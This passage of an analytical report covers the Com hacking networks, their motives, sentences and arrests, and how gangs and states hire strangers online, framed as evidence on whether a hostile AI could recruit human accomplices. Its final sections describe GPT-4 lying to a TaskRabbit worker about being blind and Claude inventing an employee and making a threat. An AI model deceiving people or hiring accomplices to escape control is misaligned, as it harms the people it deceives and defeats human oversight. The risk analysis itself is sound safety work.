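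Unit 221B goes much further, arguing that Com crews now extorting companies learned their methods from guides to extorting children. In its view, the hackers who use these methods are violent paedophiles, learned from such people, or work closely with them.

The best evidence for the first part is that some of the crews' behaviour makes little commercial sense. Death threats make a company's lawyers more likely to refuse payment, and the lawyers want a credible assurance that the thieves will delete the data. The guides advise overwhelming the victim and offer only empty talk of trust, an approach that might work on a frightened child. Unit 221B infers that the crews are following instructions written for a different kind of victim.

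That is plausible, but similar methods don't establish who is using them. Com members were already harassing and swatting people for attention, and could have started doing the same to companies without reading a guide. The firm also wants to persuade victims not to pay, and the group it describes has repeatedly threatened Nixon, its chief researcher. The firm's long experience of the Com makes its view worth taking seriously, but its article doesn't provide the evidence about named people needed to support the claim that the hackers have personal ties to abusers.

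### How large the overlap is

Nobody appears to have measured the overlap. The closest figure is Unit 221B's estimate that hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, within a much larger population commit the most violent crimes. Nixon told a conference that most children drawn to the Com leave and that most active participants remain low risk, CyberScoop reported.

Unit 221B's estimate seems to cover a broader population than the FBI's count of members, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. Neither figure separates hackers from other members, so they can't show what proportion of hackers are violent.

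Arrest records might eventually show how much the hacking and violent networks overlap. For *Beyond the Headlines*, the Canadian researcher Marc-André Argentino collected records of 194 arrests linked to the Com between 2020 and 2025. He warned that some cases involved only cybercrime and others only child exploitation, but he did not publish how many involved both. The Week cites a later total of 295 arrests in 33 countries.

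The 2025 data included 1,531 victims of swatting and 646 victims of cybercrime. We can't tell from these numbers how common each type of offender is, because one person can make hundreds of hoax calls. Argentino also had restricted access to records, or lacked information because of the offender's age, in 65 of the 194 cases. To measure the overlap, a researcher would need to check how many of the people convicted of hacking companies also have convictions for violence or child abuse. Even that would miss crimes that never led to charges.

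### Why the label misleads

Official descriptions of "the Com" don't always cover the same people. The FBI includes ransomware and corporate break-ins, but Europol's account of its 2026 operation mentions neither. Nothing in the criminal convictions of Scattered Spider's hackers supports the idea that they are nihilists who want to destroy society, but someone who reads Europol's description and then learns that the group comes from the Com could easily conclude that they are.

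Resolver's *Weaponised Loneliness* (2026), a briefing on online harm, calls the label "necessary yet imperfect" because it covers activity that is fragmented in practice. A Council of the European Union paper accepts that the crimes vary so much that it is hard to verify they come from the same ecosystem.

In *The Pillars of the Com Network*, Argentino compares the Com to tables in a school cafeteria, where each group has its own rules but people move between them. Someone who sells swatting may have no interest in child abuse material but still sell to a person who uses the service to extort a child. On this view, some of the overlap is commercial. The seller is still partly responsible for what happens to the child, but may not share the buyer's aims.

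A hacker who will sell a service without caring what it is for may be useful to many outside employers, but someone who hurts people for status among friends may refuse dull work, or do it in a way that attracts an audience.

### What an employer would gain and lose

An outside employer could use these connections to target people in the physical world, and hackers can help find the victims. Sagar Singh and Nicholas Ceraolo belonged to a group called ViLE, which collected personal information to harass, threaten or extort people. They hacked into a US Drug Enforcement Administration portal that gave access to 16 federal law enforcement databases, and both pleaded guilty. A client could pay one person to find a victim's address and another to send the police there or throw a brick through the window.

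The employer might not need Scattered Spider for this, because the sellers of violence advertise directly. A hacker with contacts might know which sellers keep their promises, which is useful in a market full of strangers. But the services the FBI lists are attacks and threats, which would be of little use to an employer who needed someone to look after equipment or work in a building for months.

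Hiring from this world also raises the risk that the police will notice the employer's business. An FBI agent told a conference that all the bureau's field offices were investigating crimes linked to the Com. Nixon said that officers now seem to treat much of the recent violence as terrorism and make arrests much faster. Someone hired for a quiet data theft could therefore draw police attention because of an unrelated assault or a friend's threats. Other members are also a risk to the employer, since feuding groups expose one another's names and addresses.

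The case of Peter Stokes, an alleged member of Scattered Spider, shows how a threat can draw investigators' attention to a hacker. In September 2022 someone using the handle Bouquet posted a threat against Nixon, and associates discussed having her bricked. One of them regretted that McGovern-Allen was in jail. Nixon told Zetter that she alerted other researchers and law enforcement, and by March 2023 somebody had identified Bouquet as Stokes, then a schoolboy.

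Police arrested Stokes in Finland in April 2026, and he has since been extradited to the United States. The charges against him remain unproven. Microsoft had told the FBI by October 2024 that it was tracking his online activity. Anyone who hired a hacker in that position would have been hiring someone whose real name investigators had known for more than a year.

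## What drives them, and how long they last

Peter Stokes stayed free for about three years after somebody identified him as the user of the handle Bouquet. Police caught other hackers within days, and some kept offending after an arrest or a conviction. An employer would want to know what drives these young men, because they seem to want other things besides money, and some of those are hard to provide in secret.

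### Money

Several of the convicted hackers became rich. Ahmed Elbadawy, one of the four men charged alongside Tyler Buchanan, pleaded guilty in September 2026. *Early Scattered Spider member pleads guilty to cybercrime spree* (Kapko, 2026) reports that prosecutors sought forfeiture of about $17.6 million in virtual currency, luxury vehicles, jewellery and designer bags. That is more than the $11.6 million the whole conspiracy stole from individuals, perhaps because the stolen coins rose in value.

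Thalha Jubair may have had more. US investigators seized about $36 million in cryptocurrency from a server they link to him, according to Intel 471's *Scattered Spider duo sentenced to prison over TfL hack*. Prosecutors allege that Jubair moved roughly $8.4 million out of reach during the seizure, but no court has tested either claim.

These sums would make it harder for an outsider to hire such people. A hacker who already has millions has little reason to do a dull job for a few thousand dollars. The offer might still tempt someone lower down, such as a caller paid per call, but that person would have fewer skills. The handbags and cars also suggest that money is partly a way of keeping score, as it was on the Telegram leaderboards of rich SIM swappers.

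### Showing off

The best evidence of another motive comes from the sentencing of Owen Flowers and Jubair in July 2026. In remarks published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Mr Justice Turner said he was satisfied that their attack on Transport for London was "primarily motivated by selfish bravado". He did not mention a ransom demand. Poireault (2026), in *‘Selfish Bravado’ Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed*, softened "primarily" to "in part".

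The judge had good reason for the finding, because the two broadcast their progress inside the network to what he called "a small audience of like-minded enthusiasts". People who wanted only to sell data or extort money would have gained nothing from spectators and would have created witnesses. Much of what the judge knew about the hack came from videos Flowers had kept of it.

Flowers's own lawyers did not dispute the point, describing him as "an immature child trying to show off" (Sawyer, 2026, *Jail for 'Oliver Twist' hacker*). They had an interest in making the crime look childish rather than greedy, but the recordings support their description.

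One case can't show what motivates a whole network. The two men pleaded guilty, so nobody cross-examined them about their reasons. Bravado alone is also a poor explanation for the extortion alleged in Jubair's American case. The same person may want money from one victim and admiration for breaking into another.

Wounded pride seems to have played a part in ShinyHunters' reckless attack on the FBI in 2026. *Exclusive-ShinyHunters hacker in FBI data theft detained in Jordan* (Winter, Satter and Vicens, 2026) reports that on 22 September the group announced it had hacked the bureau in retaliation for an advisory published in May, which had accused it of making "exaggerated claims of access" to extort victims. The group gave the FBI a week to withdraw the accusation.

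It was strange for the group to use stolen records on thousands of FBI employees to demand a correction. It may have had other plans for the data, and its stated reason may have been a pose. But stealing from the agency that was investigating it would have been a very poor way to make money. By 3 October the people behind a ShinyHunters email account were telling Reuters that they wanted "no further escalation", and that reporters could take this as the group backing down completely.

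### Thrill, company and recruitment

The judge accepted that Flowers's neurodivergence and youth together partly explained why this kind of crime attracted him. Flowers also had a very unsettled childhood. The judge took Jubair's neurodivergence into account too, but gave neurodivergence less weight for both men because they knew their actions were seriously criminal. These findings concern only two defendants and don't support any general claim that neurodivergent people are drawn to hacking.

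The London case fits older research on how young people get involved. The National Crime Agency's *Pathways into Cyber Crime* (2017) drew on interviews with offenders and people on the fringes of offending. Many had started on websites about cheating at or modifying video games, then moved to criminal hacking forums. They cared most about completing a challenge and proving themselves to their peers, and money was not necessarily a priority. The average age of suspects in the agency's cybercrime investigations in 2015 was 17, compared with 37 in its drugs cases.

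Those interviews were with people whom the police had already found and who agreed to talk, so the sample was not representative. They also took place before teenagers could earn a share of a multimillion-dollar ransom by making phone calls. Money may matter more to young hackers now than it did then, though they evidently still like having an audience.

Jubair's lawyers offered a different explanation, according to Sawyer, calling him a "modern day Oliver Twist", after the Dickens character whom an older criminal takes into a gang of child thieves. On their account, others groomed Jubair into the group behind the attacks.

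The judge did not list grooming among the mitigating factors in his remarks. He may have rejected the claim, or he may have thought it made little difference to the culpability of an 18-year-old with a long record. Poireault reported that Jubair had 22 previous convictions and had begun offending at 14. A 14-year-old can be recruited by someone older, and the FBI says newcomers to the Com learn from established members. But the reports of the hearing don't identify who allegedly groomed Jubair.

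Both accounts could be true. Someone could have drawn Jubair in at 14, and he could have become a willing and skilled offender by 18. A recruit's motive matters to whoever hires him. A recruit who joined because an older person flattered and directed him might follow instructions from another such person, but one who hacks to impress friends is more likely to change the plan when the friends get bored.

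### Offers of a way out

In October 2023, ten months before the London attack, police visited Flowers' home and served a notice telling him to stop making hoax calls that reported serious crimes to the emergency services. They also offered an intervention to steer him towards legal and ethical uses of his skills, but he declined. Poireault describes the offer as training and guidance on computer misuse law from West Midlands Police.

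That description resembles Cyber Choices, a British programme led by the National Crime Agency and run with regional and local police. It tries to reach young people who are committing minor computer offences, or seem likely to, and show them legal ways to use the same skills. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that the US Congress explore funding for similar programmes for juveniles.

Voluntary participation makes it hard to tell whether such programmes work. Young people who accept are probably less committed to crime than those who refuse, so they might later commit fewer offences even if the programme had no effect. A fair test would need to offer places at random, or compare similar areas with and without the programme.

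The evidence about warnings aimed at a whole population is better. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied cheap online services that knock a chosen target offline, which young gamers often used against one another. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling young people in Britain who looked for these services that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones kept rising.

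This suggests that a timely warning can put off casual offenders, who may not have realised that they were breaking the law. But by the time of the London attack, Flowers had already received a warning in person and was on bail over ransomware attacks on American companies. He was still under investigation for those attacks when the judge sentenced him. After his arrest in September 2024, he broke his new bail conditions in October 2024 and again in May 2025.

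Jubair took part in the London attack while under an 18-month Youth Rehabilitation Order, a community sentence for offenders under 18, for offences connected to LAPSUS$. The judge said his history showed "a level of persistence undeterred by police involvement and court appearances".

### Sentences and time to arrest

Sentences for these crimes have varied widely. Prosecutors recommended eight years for Noah Urban and his lawyer asked for five, but the judge imposed ten, according to Security Boulevard's *20-year-old Scattered Spider Member Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* (2025). Urban complained to Brian Krebs from a Florida jail that the judge had ignored his age.

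Mr Justice Turner gave age considerable weight. He started from six years for each man on the Transport for London charge. He lowered this to five and a half years for Flowers, who had only just turned 17 when the attack began, then reduced it for his guilty plea and added ten months for the offences involving two American health systems. He raised it to six and a half years for Jubair, who was 16 months older and had previous convictions, then reduced it for his guilty plea. Each man received a total of five years and six months.

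The table below lists the main cases. The dates for Urban come from TechRadar's *US judge sentences Scattered Spider member sentenced to 10 years in prison*, and the date and place of Buchanan's arrest come from Martin. The terms for the other three men in Buchanan's case come from InternetUA's *У США хакера засудили до шести років ув’язнення за крадіжку криптовалют* (2026), and their ages from KrebsOnSecurity. The details of Stokes's arrest come from Muncaster's *Alleged Scattered Spider Member Extradited to US* (2026).

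| Person | Age | First offence in the case | Arrest or charge | Time elapsed | Sentence and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah Urban | 20 at sentencing | August 2022 | Arrested January 2024 | 17 months | 10 years, August 2025 |
| Tyler Buchanan | 24 at sentencing | September 2021 | Arrested June 2024, Spain | 33 months | 6 years, November 2026 |
| Ahmed Elbadawy | 24 in June 2026 | September 2021, when the conspiracy began | Charged November 2024 | Up to 38 months, to charge | 3 years 9 months |
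| Evans Osiebo | 21 in June 2026 | As above | Charged November 2024 | Up to 38 months, to charge | 3 years 9 months |
| Joel Evans | 26 in June 2026 | As above | Charged November 2024 | Up to 38 months, to charge | 2 years |
| Owen Flowers | 18 at sentencing | 31 August 2024 | Arrested 6 September 2024 | 6 days | 5 years 6 months, July 2026 |
| Thalha Jubair, London case | 20 at sentencing | 31 August 2024 | Arrested July 2025, over the retail attacks | About 10 months | 5 years 6 months, July 2026 |
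| Thalha Jubair, US case | As above | May 2022 (alleged) | Charges unsealed September 2025 | 40 months, to charge | Unproven; wanted in the US |
| Peter Stokes | 19 in July 2026 | Alleged; researchers or police had his name by March 2023 | Arrested April 2026, Finland | 37 months from identification | Unproven; extradited June 2026 |

The clearest cases are Urban, arrested 17 months after his first offence, and Buchanan, arrested 33 months after his. The figures for Jubair and for Flowers (six days) are less useful for measuring the length of a criminal career, because both were already known to police when they attacked Transport for London.

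The table includes only people who were caught or charged. Hackers who quit without being arrested, or who are still active, can't be counted, but including them would lengthen the typical time. The first offence in a court case is only the first that prosecutors chose to charge, so the hacker may have started earlier. There is also some bias in the other direction, because a teenager whom police stop after a week of minor fraud rarely makes the news.

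Even so, a delay of a year or two gives a hacker time to carry out many attacks. Winter and colleagues cite Reuters reporting that the authorities struggle with these groups because prosecuting minors is complicated, the groups are chaotic and informal, and many victims of extortion decline to help investigators.

Police may already know who a suspect is during the delay. Stokes was still a schoolboy when somebody identified him, and investigators may have needed to gather evidence or wait for him to travel. The charges concern a luxury jewellery retailer from which hackers allegedly demanded $8 million. It refused to pay, but lost more than $2 million to disruption and repairs.

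The hackers appear to worry about being watched. According to Intel 471, American prosecutors allege that the intruders in Jubair's case broke into the federal court system, opened a magistrate judge's inbox and searched it for "subpoena" and "scattered spider". If that is true, they committed another serious crime to find out how much investigators knew.

### The ShinyHunters arrests of 2026

The authorities moved much faster after the attack on the FBI, although the first arrest came before the group announced the attack. On 15 September 2026, Dutch police arrested Pepijn van der Stap, aged 24, in Amsterdam. A court later ordered him held for another 90 days, according to ABC News' *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention* (2026). The FBI's director called him one of the group's alleged leaders, but the Dutch police said only that they suspected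 him of playing a role in the group.

Because of information on his laptop, they also suspect van der Stap of trying to arrange two murders. Police said this suspicion had nothing to do with the ShinyHunters investigation. He has not been convicted of any of these offences.

In 2023 a Dutch court sentenced Van der Stap to four years for crimes including extortion and money laundering (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Amsterdam man arrested over links to ShinyHunters hacking group*). Greig reports that he left prison in 2026, so the new arrest came less than nine months after his release. The international media had widely presented him as a criminal turned security professional, according to KSL's *Dutch 'reformed hacker' arrested in ShinyHunters investigation, police and boss say*. If the allegations are right, a prison term, a job and public praise did not keep him away from crime.

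Rey was then detained in Jordan at the end of September. Krebs had already identified him in November 2025, when he was 16, and quoted him as saying that he had left data theft and extortion and was cooperating with law enforcement. ShinyHunters continued into 2026, claiming attacks on the games company Rockstar and on Canvas, software that many American schools use.

Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether Rey was helping the police in 2025 or only said so because a journalist had contacted his father. Both possibilities were bad for his associates, who either had been working with an informant for ten months or were working with someone whose real name was public and who was willing to claim he was an informant.

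After the arrest, two of Reuters' sources said Rey was helping the FBI and other forces find the rest of the group. One source said he was taking investigators through his devices and digital correspondence.

The security firm Cyble has gone further, saying that police were using Rey's access while he was in custody, according to ThreatRoundup's summary. If so, anyone who wrote to him during that time might have been writing to a police officer. Police do sometimes take over suspects' accounts, and this would explain why Reuters could no longer reach ShinyHunters through its usual account from 29 September. But the group's other members could equally have abandoned the account after hearing about the arrest.

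Cyble's claim is therefore plausible but thinly supported. Its chronology is also inconsistent, placing Rey in custody by 28 September but dating the arrest to 3 October, the day Reuters published its story. Cyble may have confused the date of the arrest with the date of the report. Meanwhile, an impostor posing as Rey on Telegram was announcing Rey's detention. For some weeks, then, a message from "Rey" could have come from the teenager, the police or an impostor.

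On 9 October, the FBI announced the arrest of a 54-year-old Canadian security executive. He is charged with conspiring to threaten the confidentiality of information in order to extort money, and with interfering with commerce by threats. Muncaster reported that he had written a handbook for business leaders on negotiating with extortionists. The charges are unproven. If prosecutors prove them, the case would show that an older professional, and not only adolescents, could find a place in this world.

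Earlier arrests had not stopped ShinyHunters. In June 2025 French authorities announced the arrest of four alleged members, including the person behind an account called ShinyHunters, according to Sophos' *Taking the shine off BreachForums*. The thefts from Salesforce customers continued that summer. The group that returned in November 2026 says it will now use a single account on the Exploit forum and avoid forums like BreachForums, a market for stolen data that police have repeatedly closed. That would be sensible, and it suggests that at least some of the remaining hackers learn from other people's arrests.

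### What an employer could count on

This might not matter to an employer who needed one short job done. If the investigation took as long as those in the Urban and Buchanan cases, a hacker would probably finish a week's work long before the police arrived.

The chance of an arrest rises with more people and more time. Suppose the risk is constant and hackers last 17 to 33 months on average before arrest. Each would then have roughly a 3 to 6 per cent chance of arrest in any month. If five of them worked for six months, the chance of at least one arrest would be about 60 to 84 per cent. This is only an illustration. It is based on two people who were caught, so the true risk is probably lower. It also treats arrests as independent, although one suspect's phone can lead police to the next.

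The danger continues long after the job is finished, because investigators can still recover messages from a device, as the recordings on Flowers's computer show. Buchanan waited 29 months between arrest and sentence. A suspect who waits that long has plenty of time to consider what he could offer prosecutors, and a reason to do so, since sentences have ranged from two years to ten.

Secrecy also conflicts with one of the main rewards, which is boasting to friends. Mr Justice Turner's findings suggest that this was a large part of the motive for Flowers and Jubair. An employer can pay and praise a hacker secretly, but if it lets him boast, his friends will have something to tell the police.

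Whether they would obey a client is harder to judge, because nobody has shown that either man was working for one. Flowers ignored a police notice and broke bail conditions when the penalty could have been prison. An anonymous employer could threaten him only with the loss of a fee, and so would have less hold over him than a court did. Someone who defies the police may still do what a friend or paymaster asks, and if Jubair's lawyers were right that he was groomed, somebody once managed to direct a gifted teenager. But that would have taken time and personal influence, which a stranger placing an order doesn't have.

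## Taking paid orders from an unseen employer

Extortion gangs and governments have hired burglars, arsonists and couriers over chat, even though a stranger placing an order that way has no personal hold on the person who takes it. Often they didn't tell the people they hired who the client was. A hostile AI would also have to hire people it could never meet, so the record of these human employers is the closest available evidence on whether it would succeed.

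### Sending agents into law firms

The Silent Ransom Group, a Russia-based gang that security firms also call Luna Moth and Chatty Spider, steals data and threatens to publish it. It has mainly targeted American law firms since the spring of 2023. Its callers pose as IT support, and if a call fails, the gang sends someone to the victim's office to copy files onto a storage device, according to the FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026).

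In early October 2026, an unidentified person published thousands of messages, apparently from the gang's internal chats between August 2025 and September 2026. According to *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026), the gang recruited people for these visits by buying Telegram advertisements that looked like ordinary offers of nightclub promotion, courier or security work, apparently aimed at Russian speakers. It called the recruits "agents" and listed them by number and city. It listed one 17-year-old as available despite knowing that the recruit was a minor.

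The gang's apparent leader estimated in February that only one recruit in ten was usable. Some disappeared with the money and others turned back at the office entrance. At that rate, the gang would have to recruit fifty people to get five it could use, and the other forty-five could tell the police what they had learned.

It is unclear how much the recruits knew. One member suggested explaining the whole scheme only to people the gang fully trusted. A recruit might have answered the advertisement in good faith, but someone told to pose as a technician and copy a law firm's files would surely suspect a crime.

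At least one visit seems to have worked. During negotiations, a law firm's representative told the gang that the firm knew somebody had entered its New York office and copied files, and that its executives had authorised a $1 million payment. The name of one chat channel suggests that an agent had been caught in Chicago. In the messages, the gang also claims about $200 million in settlements from dozens of firms. Most of its thefts begin with a phone call, so that total is weak evidence of the agents' success.

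The leak is partly corroborated. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, linked addresses in the messages to known extortions by the gang, but it did not vouch for the rest. Martin found real extortion mixed with boasting, abandoned plans and violent fantasies. Google's security researchers were cautious about the office visits even before the leak. In *Seeking Counsel*, Reams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) judged that the intrusions they had seen were probably connected to the gang, but they had little forensic evidence. No ransom demand had followed either, perhaps because the visitors left with nothing worth selling.

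The gang appears to have supervised its callers more closely than its agents. *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (Palmer, 2026) reports that callers received scripts with advice on handling a suspicious victim. While the caller kept the victim calm, a colleague operated the victim's computer and coordinated with the caller in a group chat. An agent standing in a lobby had no such colleague, which may be one reason so many agents lost their nerve.

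### Sabotage for Russia

European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officers after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia began to outsource sabotage to people it could recruit online. Moscow denies this. Two think tanks, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC, have counted the incidents together. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, involving 172 people, about 95 per cent of whom had no formal tie to Russian intelligence.

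Nearly all of them did it for money. Only forty-four, or 26 per cent, had a criminal record. Eleven were under 18 and another fourteen were 18 to 21, so about one in seven were the same age as most Com members. Recruiters found the young ones on TikTok and Telegram, sometimes presented the tasks as a game, and often hid who the client was.

People who carry out an attack for pay may not know who ordered it. In March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine, and filmed it. The video reached Dylan Earl, aged 20, who was in contact with the Russian paramilitary group Wagner. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that British investigators concluded the three did not know they were working for Russia. Earl did know, but sources differ on how he became involved.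 ICCT puts his group among those who offered their services to Russia, while Sahuquillo writes that Wagner reached him through Telegram.

ICCT identified 26 people with clear pro-Kremlin views, and all but one knew they were working for Russian intelligence. They tended to take on more ambitious attacks and earned more, often several thousand euros, while most people who travelled abroad for a job received only a few hundred. Supporters who knew whom they were working for were a minority, and most of them were still willing to take payment.

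Some recruits believed in a cause their client didn't share, and the client could use that belief by lying about its purpose. After the British riots of 2024, Russian-backed Telegram channels posed as far-right groups and offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle and £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque. In another case, Russian handlers posted a bounty in a white supremacist chat group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the target house.

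### How often saboteurs deliver

The German broadcaster DW reported that in the first edition of the same research, 89 of 110 known acts up to July 2025 went ahead and the authorities foiled 21. That success rate of about four in five is almost certainly too high, because intelligence services keep some foiled plots secret and nobody counts the recruits who stopped answering messages.

Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security think tank, called mass recruitment over social media "trash fishing" because so few approaches succeed. He was quoted in *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP. Both assessments can be true, because most people who see an advertisement never do anything, while plots that get far enough for the authorities to record them usually go ahead. Recruiters can accept a low response because advertisements and chat accounts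 are cheap.

The chance of getting caught is harder to estimate. ICCT's 172 people are only those who were identified. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and ICCT notes that the authorities rarely identify the perpetrators. ICCT's list has only fifteen German incidents for all four years. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but the difference is large enough that a good number of paid saboteurs could have gone undetected. But Richard Moore, then head of the British intelligence service MI6, said in 2024 that criminals working for Russia were unreliable and that the authorities could usually round them up.

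Russia evidently keeps the recruits who prove useful, even though they are often called disposable agents. In the dataset of 145 people in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026), more than a third took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in more than one country.

About 90 per cent of the people in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person, and friends played a large part in recruiting the young. Some Ukrainian refugees heard from people they had known before the war. Schuurman describes hierarchical networks in which intelligence officers work through handlers and intermediaries. Recruits did not see the client, but many knew and trusted someone further down the chain. An AI without a trusted contact of this kind would be relying on the weakest version of the method.

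### Iran and the Swedish gangs

The Iranian cases depend even more on people who already know one another. Sweden's Security Service said in 2024 that Iran was using Swedish criminal networks to attack Israeli and other targets. In March 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned the Foxtrot gang, which is notorious in Sweden for hiring teenagers to carry out shootings. The Treasury accused the gang of organising an attack on the Israeli embassy in Stockholm in January 2024 on Iran's behalf. Police found an explosive device outside the embassy and destroyed it.

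These are official accusations, not court findings, and neither agency gave figures for recruits or pay. ICCT hypothesizes that Russia may have subcontracted some of its Scandinavian sabotage to Iran, which would explain why ICCT found so few incidents there. Iran needed an arrangement with the gang's leaders, and the gang handled discipline. A teenager who takes a job from a gang has heard of his employer and has reason to fear it, but he may never learn that a government is behind the job.

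Someone has also advertised direct recruitment for Iran. According to Breached.Company, a security blog, a reporter from the British radio station LBC answered a Telegram channel in April 2026 that offered, in English and Hebrew, well-paid work for Iran's intelligence service. An automated account greeted the reporter and quickly handed over to an "agent". A recruit would have had no evidence that the work was for Iran beyond the channel's claim, which anyone could have made.

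### Hosting laptops for North Korea

North Korea uses Americans for duller work that lasts much longer. Its IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities and send their earnings home to fund the country's weapons programmes. An American employer mails the new hire a laptop and expects it to connect from the United States, so someone there has to receive it, plug it in and keep it running. A home full of these laptops is called a laptop farm. The workers control the laptops from abroad, sometimes through a small device attached to the laptop, and often do the job they were hired for. *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one cluster of these workers applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025.

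The best-documented host is Christina Chapman of Arizona. In March 2020 an unknown person contacted her on LinkedIn and asked her to be the American face of a company. From October 2020 she received laptops at home for workers who held jobs at more than 300 US companies, and she shipped dozens of other laptops abroad. The US Department of Justice put the scheme's revenue at more than $17 million. Investigators searched her home in October 2023 and seized over 90 laptops. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850, about 1 per cent of the scheme's revenue.

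Chapman knew that she was breaking the law. In messages quoted in her indictment, she asked others to handle certain employment forms because falsifying them could send her to federal prison. The scheme required her to know that the paperwork was false, but not who the workers were.

Her case is closer than a warehouse fire to what a hostile AI might want. For about three years, she looked after equipment and lent the operation a legal address, working for people she knew online. The work was safe, paid regularly, and began with something that resembled a normal job. We can't tell from one case how many people would accept such an offer or how many hosts the authorities never find. But she lasted longer than most of the convicted hackers from the Com.

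### Where remote hiring breaks down

The first weakness is poor vetting. The journalists who worked with OCCRP invented a 26-year-old Estonian called Valeri Ivanov, with a social media profile and a fake identity document. In July 2024 they had him contact a Telegram account called Privet Bot, which had advertised on a Wagner-linked channel with about 550,000 subscribers. The recruiter accepted the document, asked about military experience, and soon offered $10,000 for destroying military equipment or killing someone. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper by the British defence think tank RUSI based on an expert workshop in Warsaw, describes similar experiences among other researchers who posed as recruits. Recruiters asked them for a copy of a passport or basic personal details and didn't check what they sent.

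A police officer could pass as a recruit just as a reporter can. Employers limit the damage an infiltrator can do by giving recruits small tasks first. ICCT found that many recruits began with simple, poorly paid tasks and moved on to arson or explosives for more money, and the Silent Ransom Group's paid tests served the same purpose. This precaution takes time, and a patient undercover officer could complete the small tasks too.

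The employer also has to find out whether the job was done. Privet Bot's recruiter wanted a video even of a practice run, and the London arsonists filmed their fire. A video is convenient for a client in another country, but it is evidence against everyone who handles it, and it can be faked. Privet Bot's own advertisement passed off footage of unrelated accidents as fires its saboteurs had started in Romania. After a network run by Russian military intelligence tried to burn equipment at a Lithuanian factory in September 2024, it sent a Cuban man to inspect the damage. An inspector can confirm what happened, but he is one more person who could talk.

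As with the Com's hired callers, either side can cheat the other over payment. Some of the Silent Ransom Group's recruits took the money and vanished, and saboteurs who agree to be paid afterward often don't get the promised sum. RUSI reports offers ranging from a few dollars for graffiti to $400 for installing a camera, but says several saboteurs received nothing. The 18-year-old convicted of burning an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 had been promised €10,000 and got a used car. He could hardly complain to anyone, so the client lost little by cheating him beyond the chance to use him again and one of his reasons to stay quiet.

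Cryptocurrency lets a client pay across borders without opening a bank account, but the payments can be traced. In one case that RUSI describes, three saboteurs working for Russian military intelligence each received about $1,000 from the same broker's wallet, and analysts traced all three payments to a common source. The recruit also has to convert the coins into ordinary money. Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager paid about $600 in bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland, travelled there from Denmark to cash it out.

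Recruits may also betray their employer, which can protect itself by telling them little and working through intermediaries. A German security official told the OCCRP journalists that low-level agents often don't know whether they are working for organised crime or a secret service. Such recruits can't tell the police much. But the method requires discipline from the people at the top, and *Russia's low-level agents*, Schuurman's full article, finds that Russian intelligence officers carelessly exposed some of their direct links to recruits.

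The Silent Ransom Group worried that its agents would steal from it or go to the FBI. Its members talked about tracking the agents and forming a "punishment" group to intimidate them, although Martin found no sign that they carried this out. A gang's threats are credible because it might have people nearby. A hostile AI would have to hire those people too, and they could also betray it. The gang's own messages eventually leaked. A similar leak could be far more serious for a hostile AI, because its messages might reveal that it was an AI.

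### When the client is an AI

The best-known early test of an AI hiring a person took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, were testing the model for dangerous abilities. They had it ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

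OpenAI published this exchange in its own safety documentation, so it almost certainly happened. But a researcher operated the website for the model and gave it hints, and the favour was trivial. The worker guessed correctly and still accepted a poor excuse, but we can't infer from one person's reaction how people would respond to an illegal request.

In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its office. Claude could email staff at Andon Labs, a partner in the experiment, and ask them to restock the shelves. The staff knew they were working for an AI. At one point Claude described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. A helper who didn't know the client was an AI might have become suspicious. That version of Claude is long out of date, and current models would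 probably stay consistent for much longer.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets people list their skills and rates so that AI agents can book and pay them for tasks in the physical world. Those who sign up know that the client may be an AI, and evidently don't mind. But an AI agent on such a site normally works for a person or company. An open marketplace for errands is also a poor place to hire someone for a crime such as burglary.

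These cases show that a model can ask a stranger for help and lie about what it is, and that some people will knowingly work for an AI. None involved an AI hiring criminals on its own initiative. In the two tests, people set up the situation, and the work was harmless.

The criminal cases suggest that many recruits would not look closely enough to notice that their employer was an AI. Privet Bot greeted people with preset menus before a person took over the chat, and the recruiter's messages were brusque and included smiley faces. Someone used to clients like that would have little reason to suspect an AI that wrote in the same way. They would be more likely to suspect that the client was a police officer or a swindler, and an AI would have to overcome that suspicion, as human recruiters do.

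## What AI can already do without them

A hostile AI wouldn't have to win a stranger's trust for any job it could do itself, so its need for hackers from the Com depends on which of their skills software already has. To extort a company, a crew researches its staff, sends messages, makes phone calls, moves through the network, negotiates a ransom and launders it. Some gangs also send a person to the building. By late 2026, AI could write deceptive messages about as well as experts and break into some well-defended networks on its own. There is much less evidence that it can negotiate a ransom or launder money, and it can't go anywhere in person.

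### Researching people and writing to them

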